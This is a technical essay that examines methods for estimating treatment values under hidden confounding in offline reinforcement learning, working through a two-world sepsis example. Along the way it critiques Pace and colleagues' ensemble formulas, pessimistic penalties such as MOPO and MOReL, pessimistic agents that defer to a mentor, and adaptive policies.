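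3. The value network takes the state, the action and the context, and predicts the *return*, the total discounted reward from that point on if the doctors stay in charge. It outputs probabilities over 200 quantiles of the return instead of one number.

Pace and colleagues apply this to a simulation of sepsis patients in which diabetes is the hidden factor, and to real intensive-care records from a hospital in Bern. In the simulation, the reward comes only at the end of an episode, so they train the value network on the return that actually followed. For the real records, they train it on the next reward plus its own estimate of the next state's value.

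The definition of a compatible world also includes the distribution of starting states and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, but the trained networks leave both out. Training therefore checks whether a world model fits the actions and returns, but not whether it reproduces how patients' conditions change. A model that passes this check may still fail the full definition, and it can't simulate a patient's stay under a new policy.

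### The training objective

Training adjusts all three networks together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in\tau;\;z\sim\nu_w(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\log\pi_{b,w}(a\mid s,z)+\alpha\log Q_w^{\pi_b}(s,a,z)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\nu_w(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $w$ labels the world and $\nu_w(z\mid\tau)$ is the encoder's output for the stay $\tau$. This is a version of the *evidence lower bound*, the usual objective for models with a hidden variable. The exact probability of a record would require an average over every possible context, which is too expensive, and the bound needs only contexts drawn from the encoder's output.

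The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the policy network gave to the recorded action. It is zero for a confident correct prediction and very negative for a confident wrong one.

The second term does the same for returns. The notation is loose, since $Q$ is normally a value and here it stands for the probability that the value network gave to the recorded return. The number $\alpha$ sets how much returns matter relative to actions. (In the June 2023 version it multiplies the action term instead.)

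The last term, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this patient is from the prior $p(z)$, a bell curve around zero that is the same for every patient. The encoder's input includes the doctor's action, so without this penalty the encoder could copy the action into $z$, and the policy network could then predict it correctly every time. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for putting information about a patient into the context.

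With $\alpha=\beta=1$, this objective can give World 1 and World 2 the same score for a patient who received A and recovered. World 1 has no hidden factor, so the penalty is zero and the score is $\log 0.5+\log 0.6=-1.20$. In World 2, such a patient is responsive with probability $0.2925/0.30=0.975$. If the encoder outputs exactly that probability, the first two terms average $-0.63$, the penalty is 0.58, and the total is again $-1.20$.

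When both weights are 1 and the encoder is exact, the objective equals the log-probability of the record, which here is $\log 0.30$. Compatible worlds by definition assign the record the same probability, so training on this objective does not favor one world over the other, and an ensemble can in principle contain both.

With other weights, the two worlds no longer tie. With $\beta=0.5$, World 2's best possible score for this patient rises to $-0.88$, while World 1's stays at $-1.20$. With $\beta=2$, World 2's best possible score falls to $-1.63$. A low $\beta$ therefore favours worlds with strong confounding, and a high $\beta$ favours worlds with none. Pace and colleagues suggest tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on prediction performance in a held-out 10% of the data. But those records come from the same doctors as the rest, so they contain no information about which $\beta$ gives the right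 amount of confounding.

### What varies between worlds and what varies within one

For each world, Pace and colleagues randomly pick the number of context dimensions (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) and the prior variance of each dimension (1, 0.1 or 0.01), which gives 15 possible combinations. Their main text also mentions varying the network architecture, but the appendix gives one architecture per dataset.

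The choice of settings mostly affects which of many equally good solutions training happens to reach, so each combination is not a different theory of what is hidden. Networks with a 16-number context can ignore 15 of the numbers, and networks with a single number can still represent World 2 by using positive values for responsive and negative values for resistant. The prior variance matters even less in principle. If it falls from 1 to 0.01, the networks can multiply the context by ten and produce the same outputs without increasing the penalty term.

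For each world, the model is trained five times with the same settings, each time on a different *bootstrap*, a random resample of the data. The final ensembles had 10 worlds for the sepsis simulation and 15 for the real records, which makes 50 and 75 trained models.

The two levels are what separate delphic from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two worlds give these estimates for the success rate of A if everyone receives it:

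| | Estimates from five bootstraps | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.0002 |
| Second world | 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |

The epistemic part is the average of the last column, 0.0002. The delphic part is the variance of the averages, 0.01. The aleatoric part comes from the average width of all the distributions that the models predict.

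The separation is not quite complete. An average of five runs still contains about a fifth of the run-to-run variance, so some sampling error ends up in the delphic figure. In the table that error is 0.00004 and hardly matters, though with few patients it could. Overfitting can cause a worse problem, which resampling can't fix. If large contexts make the networks overfit in the same way in all five runs, averaging doesn't remove the resulting error. This error differs from that of a world with a small context, so it counts as delphic even when nothing is hidden.

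### From a world to the value of a new policy

Once a world has a context distribution and a value for each action in each context, the obvious way to predict what happens if everyone receives A is to average A's value over the contexts in their natural proportions. This calculation, called *adjustment*, gave 0.40 for World 2.

Pace and colleagues print a different formula in their main text:

$$Q_w^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu_w(z)}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b,w}(a\mid s,z)}\,Q_w^{\pi_b}(s,a,z)\right]$$

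The fraction comes from *importance sampling*, a way of making cases from one policy represent another. A case counts for more if the new policy takes the recorded action more often than the doctors did. Take a new policy that gives A and B with equal probability to everyone. For A in World 2, the formula gives

$$0.5\times\frac{0.5}{0.9}\times0.65+0.5\times\frac{0.5}{0.1}\times0.15\approx0.18+0.375\approx0.56$$

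which is wrong. The fraction is there to undo the doctors' selection, and that selection exists only among the patients who received A, nine in ten of whom are responsive. The formula draws contexts from the whole population, where there is nothing to undo. If one draws them from the patients who received A, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 and the answer is $0.325+0.075=0.40$.

For B the error is larger.

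| | Adjustment | Formula, contexts from all patients | Formula, contexts from patients on that treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in World 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A in World 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| B in World 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B in World 2 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Delphic variance of A | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Delphic variance of B | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

A success rate of 139% is impossible. The delphic variances are also reversed when the two worlds have equal weights. The formula gives almost no disagreement about A, where the worlds differ, and a great deal about B, where they agree.

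The appendix and the first version of the paper by Pace and colleagues give a variant of the formula that takes stays from the dataset and draws a context from the encoder's output for each. This gives 0.40 if one uses only stays in which the patient received A. Read literally, however, the notation refers to the whole dataset, where an accurate encoder's outputs average to the population's distribution of contexts, so the result is 0.56 again. The code behind the experiments may differ from the printed formula.

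Even with the right contexts, the result depends on the new policy in a way that it shouldn't. The share of context $z$ among patients who received $a$ is $P(z\mid a)=\nu(z)\,\pi_b(a\mid z)/P(a)$, where $P(a)$ is the overall share of patients on $a$. Putting this into the formula for a single decision gives

$$\sum_z P(z\mid a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a\mid z)}\,Q(a,z)=\frac{\pi(a)}{P(a)}\sum_z\nu(z)\,Q(a,z)$$

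The sum on the right is the adjusted value, and the factor in front rescales it according to how often the new policy gives A. But the chance that A works in a randomly chosen patient doesn't depend on how often a hospital uses it. The factor equals 1 in the table only because the new policy and the doctors both give A half the time. For a policy that gives A to everyone, the factor is 2, and the formula returns 0.80 in World 2 and 1.20 in World 1. For a policy that gives A to one patient in ten, it returns 0.08 in World 2.

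The factor belongs in the calculation of a policy's overall value, where each action should count in proportion to its use. For the policy that gives A and B equally, the overall value is $0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.50=0.45$. In the value of a single action, the factor distorts the delphic variance by the square of the ratio. The variance of A becomes 0.04 for the policy that always gives A and 0.0004 for the one that gives it to a tenth of patients. The variance is zero for an action that the policy never takes, whatever values the worlds imply for that action.

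The appendix describes an alternative that drops the fraction and averages the value network over contexts drawn from the prior. For a single decision this is ordinary adjustment, and Pace and colleagues report promising results with it. They also tested adjustment on 5,000 simulated records from their three-action version of the two-world example. Two of the actions behave like A, with a success rate of 60% in the records but 41% if everyone receives them. The third behaves like B, with a rate of 50% in both cases. The ensemble's estimates were 0.46 ± 0.29 and 0.59 ± 0.28 for the first two actions and 0.53 ± 0.02 for the third. The second estimate is close to the misleading 60% in the records, but the spread is much larger for the two confounded actions than for the third.

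### Only the first step changes

Even adjustment is not enough for sepsis treatment, which involves many decisions. The value network predicts the return when doctors, who know the context, make every later decision, and changing the probability of the current action does not change those later decisions. Pace and colleagues do describe the estimate as "over one step", and it is hard to extend it further without a model of how patients move between states.

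The one-step estimate can greatly understate the delphic variance. Suppose a stay has 13 blocks, each a fresh copy of the two-world example, with a reward of 1 for each success and no discounting. Whether the patient responds to A changes at random from block to block, so the two worlds still produce identical data. Always giving A is worth $13\times0.6=7.8$ in World 1 and $13\times0.4=5.2$ in World 2. Under the one-step estimate, the doctors take over after the first block and average 0.55 per block in either world, so the values are $0.6+12\times0.55=7.2$ and $0.4+12\times0.55=7.0$. The delphic variance should be 1.69, but the one-step estimate gives 0.01.

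### Why a plateau is not coverage

Pace and colleagues tried ensembles of 5 to 20 worlds for each dataset. They used the smallest ensemble whose average delphic uncertainty was close to that of the largest. In the simulation, this average had levelled off by about ten worlds. They say further theory is needed to establish guarantees.

The same levelling off would be expected in any random sample. When computed by dividing by $W$, the variance of $W$ values drawn from a fixed distribution is, on average, $(W-1)/W$ times the true variance. That is 80% of the true variance with 5 worlds, 90% with 10 and 95% with 20. The curve flattens at the same number of worlds whether the distribution is wide or narrow.

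The ensemble's variance estimate depends on which worlds the training procedure produces, and these need not resemble the full set of compatible worlds. In the two-world example, the data allow any success rate for A between 0.3 and 0.8, and an even spread over that range has a variance of 0.021. If training only produced worlds with rates spread evenly between 0.55 and 0.60, the estimate would settle at about 0.0002, a hundredth of that, and adding more worlds from the same procedure would not reveal the difference.

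### The dependence on modelling choices

*A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) tested a close relative of these networks, the causal effect variational autoencoder. Like them, it has an encoder and networks that predict treatment and outcome from a latent context. It also reconstructs *proxies*, recorded measurements that partly reflect the hidden factor, as grip strength might reflect frailty. Several tests used simulated data for which a known formula recovers the true effect, so a persistent error had to come from the model.

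A simple linear version with a one-number context recovers the correct effect, given unlimited data and successful training. When Rissanen and Marttinen added one spare number to the context, some starting points led to a wrong effect with an indistinguishable score on the objective. This was rare from random starts, because such networks tend to leave spare dimensions unused (*posterior collapse*). When Rissanen and Marttinen tried to suppress this collapse in a ten-number version and trained it twenty times, the estimates converged to various wrong values.

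A small context can also fail. When the data included one very noisy proxy, the true hidden factor was a single number, yet a one-number context failed and a two-number context worked. The distribution assumed for the context also matters. When the hidden factor was binary but the model assumed a bell curve, the estimates were roughly right, but some error remained as the data grew, while estimates from a known formula kept improving.

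Rissanen and Marttinen ran a test in which they gave the proxies no weight. Of their tests, this is the closest to the method of Pace and colleagues, whose networks have no separate proxies to reconstruct. They prove that the best solutions then include worlds without confounding but are not limited to them. In practice, training produced models with little or no confounding. The treatment hardly depended on the context in eight of ten trained models, and depended on it slightly in the other two. An ensemble of such models would consist almost entirely of copies of World 1.

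That does not appear to have happened in the sepsis simulation. Pace and colleagues measure confounding strength by Γ, the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same action under two values of the hidden factor. In World 2, Γ is 9. On a dataset with a true Γ of 46, eight of their ten trained worlds exceeded 46. The context clearly influenced actions in those worlds, perhaps too much, although a few extreme predictions can raise Γ. A stay with many decisions also gives the encoder more information than a single treatment does.

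Pace and colleagues cite this work in support of their approach. They argue that if latent-variable models are so sensitive to assumptions, one should look for a plausible set of models that fit the data instead of trying to estimate the true distribution of the confounder. This is a fair answer to the complaint that no single model deserves trust, but it is less convincing about the spread of the ensemble. In several of the failures, the effect was identified, which means it is the same in all compatible worlds, yet the trained networks gave different estimates. An ensemble of them would therefore show delphic uncertainty where there is none, and posterior collapse could also hide real uncertainty.

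### Newer ways to get different worlds

Pace and colleagues leave open how best to approximate the compatible set. One approach is to push the models apart deliberately instead of relying on chance differences from training. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for image generators. Their simplest example has handwritten digits on green or blue backgrounds, with a hidden variable that influences both digit and colour. They ask how often the background would be blue if someone forced the digit to be 1. As with treatment A, the data allow a range of answers. When Chen and colleagues trained an earlier causal image model repeatedly from different random starts, its answers clustered near one point inside that range.

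In Chen and colleagues' own model, the hidden factor is a label that sorts images into a finite number of clusters. They prove that, under some continuity conditions, such models can match both the observed images and the effects of an intervention arbitrarily closely. They then add a term for *entropy*, the encoder's uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to, and train models with different weights on that term. Changing the weight has much the same effect as varying $\beta$, but it is done openly and on purpose. On both the digits and photographs of faces, the resulting models fit the data about equally well but give clearly different answers. Chen and colleagues do not claim that these answers cover the whole range compatible with the data. A variance computed from them would also depend on which weights the analyst tried.

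In *CAFE*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) address how to weight worlds more directly. They train one large network on many synthetic problems, each generated by a causal model drawn at random from a stated prior. Given a new dataset, the network outputs a distribution of answers in one pass, which approximates the Bayesian average over the causal models that fit the data. The weights come from a prior that anyone can inspect, rather than from chance variation in training. As in the two-world example, the exact average can stay spread out even with unlimited data. The method handles ambiguity about which variable causes which, but it assumes that the data include every relevant variable, so it doesn't yet apply to hidden confounders.

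An ensemble is sometimes unnecessary. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos build a single substitute model for planning when the record contains suitable proxies for the hidden context. Their method recovers the expected reward from recorded states, actions and rewards if the proxies meet a condition called invertibility, which roughly means that different contexts leave distinguishable traces in them. It then combines the expected reward with state transitions averaged over the doctors' behaviour.

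## How disagreement is used to mark down doubtful value estimates

To choose a treatment, a program has to reduce the values from the different world models to one number per action. The usual method is pessimistic: it lowers each estimate further when the delphic variance is larger.

### Two methods from 2020

Pace and colleagues took this idea from methods for unconfounded data. Two groups posted such methods in May 2020. Both train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state, then train a policy on episodes simulated with those networks. Without a safeguard, the policy drifts towards situations where the networks' predictions are too favourable.

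Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward of every imagined step to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures the uncertainty about the step and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the model's error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, then the penalized total is a floor under what the policy would earn in reality. The policy with the highest floor should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better, because the behaviour policy stays where data are plentiful and so incurs little penalty.

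No known $u$ has that guarantee. In practice, each network predicts a range of outcomes, and Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. They also tried the disagreement between the networks' average predictions, which worked about as well on standard simulated robots but somewhat worse on two tasks that required movements outside the data. In one, a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump from records of running. The average score was about 4,000 with the penalty and about −1,000 without it, though the results without it varied very widely.

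*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead. It trains four networks and takes the largest difference between any two of their predictions. If that difference exceeds the cutoff, the imagined episode moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a fixed penalty at every step. A policy therefore can't return to familiar states after one step past the cutoff, as it could after a few risky steps in MOPO.

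*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often falls short of expert performance even when the data contain expert decisions.

Neither method detects a hidden confounder. With plenty of records, the members of an ordinary ensemble agree on the recorded success rates, so any penalty based on disagreement disappears. MOPO's own measure also misses the confounder. In the two-world example, the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 0.49 for A and 0.50 for B, so MOPO would penalize B slightly more.

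### The algorithm, line by line

Pace and colleagues use the variance across compatible worlds as the penalty. They learn values directly from the recorded steps, without simulated episodes, so they can use world models that cannot simulate a patient's stay.

1. The analyst supplies the records, an ordinary offline learning algorithm and a value of $\lambda$.
2. The program trains the ensemble of worlds. For each state and action, it computes every world's value under the current policy $\pi$ and takes the variance, $u_d^{\pi}(s,a)$.
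3. It sets up a new value network $Q_\phi$, separate from the worlds, with arbitrary starting parameters $\phi$.
4. It draws a recorded step: state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$.
5. It computes a target for the value of that action:

$$Q'_{\text{target}} = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_\phi(s',a') - \lambda\,u_d^{\pi}(s,a)$$

6. It adjusts $\phi$ to reduce

$$\big[Q_\phi(s,a)-Q'_{\text{target}}\big]^2 + \alpha\Big[\log\sum_{\tilde a}\exp Q_\phi(s,\tilde a)-Q_\phi(s,a)\Big]$$

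and returns to step 4.

The last term in step 5 is a penalty that lowers the target for recorded actions on which the worlds disagree. Without it, the target is the one that ordinary reinforcement learning uses, known as the *Bellman target*.

The second bracket in step 6 comes from *conservative Q-learning*, an existing offline method, and deals with ordinary epistemic error. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one used to train the worlds.) The logarithm is a smooth version of the highest value among all actions. Reducing the bracket lowers whichever values are high and raises the value of the action the doctor took. Repeated updates therefore lower the inflated value of an untried action, and no recorded cases raise it again.

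This term cannot replace the delphic penalty. With $\alpha=1$ and unlimited data, it narrows A's lead over B in the two-world example from 0.10 to about 0.067, but it does not reverse their order because doctors use both treatments equally often.

The policy in step 2 changes as $Q_\phi$ improves, so the penalty would need constant recomputing. For stability, Pace and colleagues update that policy only every 8,000 training steps, or about six times in the sepsis simulation.

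Penalties also add up over an episode. The value of the next state already includes the penalty for the next action, so the value of the first action includes the penalties for all later ones. MOPO's penalties add up in the same way, which makes sense when $u$ measures the error of a single step. But $u_d$ is defined as the variance of the whole future reward, so adding it at every step counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. The one-step estimate that Pace and colleagues use avoids most of this double counting but understates the uncertainty. In the 13-block version of the two-world example, the one-step penalties for always giving A add up to $0.13\lambda$, while the variance of the total reward is 1.69. Adding the variances would be right only if the errors in different blocks were independent.

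### When the penalty changes the decision

The worlds supply only the penalty. The estimate itself still comes from the record, so for A it is 0.60 and not 0.50, the average over the two worlds. With equal weights on the worlds, A has a delphic variance of 0.01 and B has none, and the penalized values are

$$\text{A: } 0.60-0.01\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.50$$

The program switches from A to B only when $\lambda$ exceeds 10. $\lambda$ would have to be at least 20 for A's penalized value to be a true lower bound, because A succeeds only 40% of the time in World 2.

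If each success scores 10 points instead of 1, the recorded values become 6 and 5, a gap of 1. But variance grows with the square of the scale, so it rises a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, and the switch now comes at $\lambda=1$, even though the medical question hasn't changed. A penalty on the standard deviation would avoid this problem because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. The switch would come at $\lambda=1$ on either scale.

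The prior on the worlds also matters. If either world has a weight of 0.9, the delphic variance is 0.0036 and the switch comes at about 28. This is true even for an analyst who favours World 2 and so already thinks A is probably the worse treatment.

### Other forms of the penalty

Pace and colleagues also test other ways to use the variance. The table shows how each one affects treatment A, which has a high recorded value and high disagreement.

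| Form | What it changes | Value of A |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the target | Subtracts $\lambda u_d$ from the Bellman target | $0.60-0.01\lambda$ |
| Penalty on the reward | Subtracts $\lambda u_d$ from the reward | $0.60-0.01\lambda$ |
| Threshold | Ignores actions whose $u_d$ is not below $\lambda$ | None if $\lambda\le0.01$, otherwise 0.60 |
| Weighting | Multiplies the training error of each case by $\lambda/u_d$ | 0.60, but with less weight in training |
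| Worst world | Uses the lowest value in any world | 0.40 |

For a recorded step, subtracting the penalty from the value target is the same calculation as subtracting it from the reward, but methods that train on imagined episodes, such as MOPO, use the reward penalty. With either penalty, an action with a doubtful value estimate can still be chosen if its advantage is large enough.

The threshold excludes an action just past the cutoff, no matter how many more patients it would save, while an action just inside keeps its full estimate. Here a smaller $\lambda$ means more pessimism, the opposite of its effect in the penalty.

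Weighting does not change the target, so a lookup table with enough data would still learn 0.60 for A. It has more effect in a neural network, where cases share parameters and those with little disagreement influence the fit most. Weighting also works for programs that imitate doctors. If doctors use two treatments equally often and one has ten times the disagreement, the program selects that treatment for about one patient in eleven. In the two-world example, B has zero variance, so the formula fails unless the analyst adds a small constant to the denominator.

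The worst-world rule needs no $\lambda$, and it picks B unless the prior puts all its weight on World 1. But one badly trained world can then determine an action's value. In the sepsis simulation, the penalty on the target scored best, and Pace and colleagues judged both the threshold and the worst-world rule too pessimistic.

### Choosing λ without trials

Most research on offline learning takes place in simulators, where a researcher can train policies with several values of $\lambda$, run them all and keep the best. Yu and colleagues did this for MOPO and chose values ranging from 0.5 to 5 across twelve datasets. A hospital could do this only by trying the policies on patients.

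Pace and colleagues acknowledge that offline learning has "no natural validation criterion". They trained with $\lambda$ at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and kept the policy that scored best in *off-policy evaluation*, which uses held-out records to estimate how much reward a new policy would get. An evaluation that uses only the recorded data shares the bias the penalty is meant to correct. In the two-world example, it would score always giving A at 0.60 and always giving B at 0.50, so any $\lambda$ below 10 would get the best score. Evaluation can correct for a hidden factor if someone recorded it for the held-out patients, but then the factor is no longer entirely hidden.

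These values also seem puzzlingly small. In the sepsis simulation, patients who recover score +1 and those who die score −1. On that scale, the switch in the two-world example comes at 5, above all four values. The average delphic variances that Pace and colleagues plot for the simulation are about 0.001 or less. Even with $\lambda=1$, penalties of that size add up to at most about 0.02 over a 20-step episode, which can change the choice only between actions with nearly equal values. Perhaps a few actions have far larger variances, or the code rescales the variances.

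Pace and colleagues suggest asking experts how much confounding to expect and how strong a penalty they would want. They also say their method has the advantage of needing less domain expertise than methods that assume a limit on the hidden factor's influence. But a doctor can at least discuss whether frail patients are twice or ten times as likely to receive a treatment, whereas a penalty strength of $\lambda=10$ has no clinical meaning until someone fixes the reward scale and the prior.

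### Acting on the worst plausible world

An agent can also be pessimistic about whole world models, which avoids converting variance into reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that assigns a probability to each of many world models and updates those probabilities as it acts. At each step, the agent selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

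Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95. If World 1 has a probability of 0.9, the agent has to include World 2. A's worst result is then 0.40 and B's is 0.50, so the agent picks B. If World 1 has a probability of 0.96, the agent can ignore World 2 and picks A. An agent that maximized the expected success rate would switch to A much earlier, once the probability of World 1 passed 0.5. The number $\beta$ has a clearer meaning than $\lambda$, and rescaling the rewards does not affect it.

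Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. The designers do not have to list the events they fear. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the general version of the agent requires too much computation to run.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses the set of plausible worlds to check an action before an agent takes it. The aim is to bound the probability that the action causes harm under the true theory $i^*$, which nobody knows. The simplest bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every time:

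$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*) \;\le\; \sup_i \frac{P(i\mid\text{data})\;P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}$$

The numerator is a theory's current probability times the probability of harm under that theory, and "sup" means using the theory for which this product is largest. The denominator contains the prior probability of the true theory, so the analyst has to assume a minimum for it.

This bound is loose. If a failed treatment counts as harm, each of the two worlds has probability one half, and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for treatment A is $0.5\times0.6/(0.05\times0.5)=12$, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the harm were instead a rare reaction, with probability one in a thousand in World 2 and zero in World 1, the bound would be 0.02.

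A second bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory whose own probability has not fallen below a small cutoff. If the cutoff is below $\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays in this set with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound for A is 0.6, so a safety rule that blocked anything above 0.55 would stop A and allow B. The bound for A would stay at 0.6 however many records the hospital collected, because the records never change the odds between the two worlds.

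### Learning which world is true

All these methods decide how to treat doubtful value estimates before the policy acts. Tianwei Ni and colleagues object to this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (ICML 2026). They train a policy to do well on average across plausible worlds and give it a memory so that it can adjust its actions as it observes their results.

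The simplest test has two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain no plays of the second. The networks in the ensemble disagree about ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the program plays the first machine 100 times out of 100, however good the second one is. Without a penalty, it tries the second machine briefly and then settles on whichever pays better, so it loses a little when the second machine is worse and gains much more when the second machine is better.

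Results were mixed across 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks. The adaptive method was among the best in 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and in 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but in only 3 of 15 where the data covered a narrow range of behaviour. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty to their own method, a small penalty made little difference on the main benchmark and a large one clearly hurt performance, but on one hopping-robot dataset a penalty nearly doubled the score. The tasks that benefited needed different values of $\lambda$. Both Ni and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tuned their settings by running policies in the simulator.

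Adaptation would be very effective in the two-world example. Suppose a hospital gives A to every patient, with no selection by doctors. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of World 1 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the odds for the true world would reach 20 to 1 after about 37 patients on average. If World 2 is true, the experiment would cause about four more failures than giving everyone B.

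A policy trained on an ordinary ensemble never encounters World 2 in practice, so it does not learn how to respond to it. To learn this, it would have to be trained on compatible worlds that differ in the effect of A. Memory alone can even do harm, as Pace and colleagues found when they added the patient's history to conservative Q-learning. In the records, an earlier dose of A is a sign that the patient is responsive, because a doctor chose it, but a dose that the program chose itself gives no information about the patient.

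A policy also cannot adapt when it has to stay fixed after deployment, when the decision comes only once, or when the outcome arrives too late to affect the next choice. In the sepsis simulation, for instance, the reward comes too late for a program to correct that patient's treatment. Trying an uncertain action is also sometimes unacceptable. In the blog post *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, Ni gives healthcare and finance as possible examples, and accepts pessimism for policies that must be deployed directly.

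### Handing the decision to a doctor

A hospital that cannot experiment can also let the doctor choose between A and B. In the two-world example, the doctors' success rate is identified because it is the overall rate on record, 55%. Always giving B succeeds 50% of the time, and always giving A could do worse than that. A penalty strong enough to make the program switch to B would therefore avoid the worst result but still leave patients worse off than they were when doctors chose.

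Cohen and Hutter's agent can pass any decision to a mentor, possibly a human. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and computes the value the mentor would achieve. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor decides. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

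That proof does not directly apply to the hospital, because it assumes that the mentor decides from the same history that the agent has. A doctor can see whether a patient is responsive, which the program can never learn from the record, so the program may continue to need help. Pace and colleagues also advise against relying solely on their method's recommendations in clinics. Delphic uncertainty could help decide which cases to hand over. The program would act when some treatment would beat the doctors' recorded success rate in every plausible world, and would leave the other patients to the doctor.

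## What the experiments found

Pace and colleagues published their first results in June 2023. They tested the penalty on simulated sepsis patients and on real intensive-care records, and asked six doctors to judge some of the recommended treatments. The 2024 version keeps those results and adds a test problem that involves only one decision, along with several more comparisons in the simulator.

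### One decision, three actions

Pace and colleagues' simplest test uses 5,000 simulated records from the three-action version of the two-world example. In the table, A₁ and A₂ are the two actions that behave like treatment A.

| Success rate | A₁ | A₂ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate in the records | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary estimate ± epistemic uncertainty | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |
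| True rate if everyone receives it | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Average over worlds ± delphic uncertainty | 0.46 ± 0.29 | 0.59 ± 0.28 | 0.53 ± 0.02 |

A program using the ordinary estimates would choose A₁ or A₂, with no sign in the estimates that the choice was wrong. With the delphic penalty, it chose B, the best action. Choosing the highest average in the last row would still have given A₂. A₁ and A₂ have the same true rate and the same recorded rate, so the 0.13 gap between their averages must come from chance in the sampling or the training.

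The small spread for B is harder to explain. Each action appears in about a third of the records, and nobody knows how it would have worked in the other two thirds of patients. The records therefore allow any rate from 0.20 to 0.87 for A₁ and from 0.17 to 0.83 for B. Both ranges are two thirds wide, yet the ensemble's spread was about 14 times larger for A₁.

The ensemble gave B a small spread, and B is in fact unconfounded, but the records contain no evidence of that. Someone could construct another world in which the hidden factor affects B but not A₁ or A₂, and every record is as probable as in the original world. An ensemble trained on data from that world would tend to give B the same small spread, which would be wrong because B is confounded there. The difference in spread must therefore come from the training procedure or from luck.

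### Three uncertainties in a simulated ward

The larger simulation follows sepsis patients for up to 20 steps. The record includes heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and blood glucose, and at each step a simulated doctor can use any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. In one stay out of five, the patient has diabetes, which the doctor knows about but the record omits. The doctor follows a near-optimal policy but picks a random action 10% of the time, so that the data include some unusual treatments.

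Pace and colleagues started from 864 stays with Γ = 15 and no noise in the reward, then changed one property at a time. Epistemic uncertainty fell most when they added stays, and aleatoric uncertainty rose most when they added noise to the reward. Delphic uncertainty rose most when they raised Γ, and it did not fall with more data.

The theory predicts this pattern, but the lack of a decline is weak evidence because the number of stays varied only from about 200 to 864. A spread caused by different network settings would also persist as the data grew, even if it had nothing to do with confounding.

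Delphic uncertainty was also highest for vasopressors given alone. That is encouraging, because vasopressors are the only treatment in the simulator whose effect depends on diabetes. But value estimates were more certain for combinations that included a vasopressor, even though diabetes should matter for those too.

### Why the measure rises with confounding

Although the measure rises with Γ, no calculation on the records can detect hidden confounding for a single decision. World 1 has a Γ of 1 and World 2 has a Γ of 9, but they produce identical data, so any such calculation gives the same result on average in both. The full set of worlds compatible with the data is also the same in both.

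One explanation is that lowering Γ also changed the records in the simulator. Pace and colleagues lowered it by blending the doctor's policy for diabetic patients with the policy for everyone else, which changed how often each treatment appears in the data. They left the effect of diabetes as it was. When fewer patients receive a treatment, its result is unknown for more of them, so the records are compatible with a wider range of success rates.

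In an invented example with two treatments, a fifth of the patients are diabetic. The range for each treatment is as wide as the share of patients who did not receive it.

| How doctors choose | Γ | Share on A | Width for A | Width for B | Average width over recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for 90% of everyone | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| A for 90% of non-diabetics and 10% of diabetics | 9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
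| A for 74% of everyone, at random | 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The average width doubles as Γ goes from 1 to 9, but it also doubles when doctors' treatment choices vary more for no reason, as in the last row. A test that changed Γ while holding the frequency of each treatment fixed would separate the two effects.

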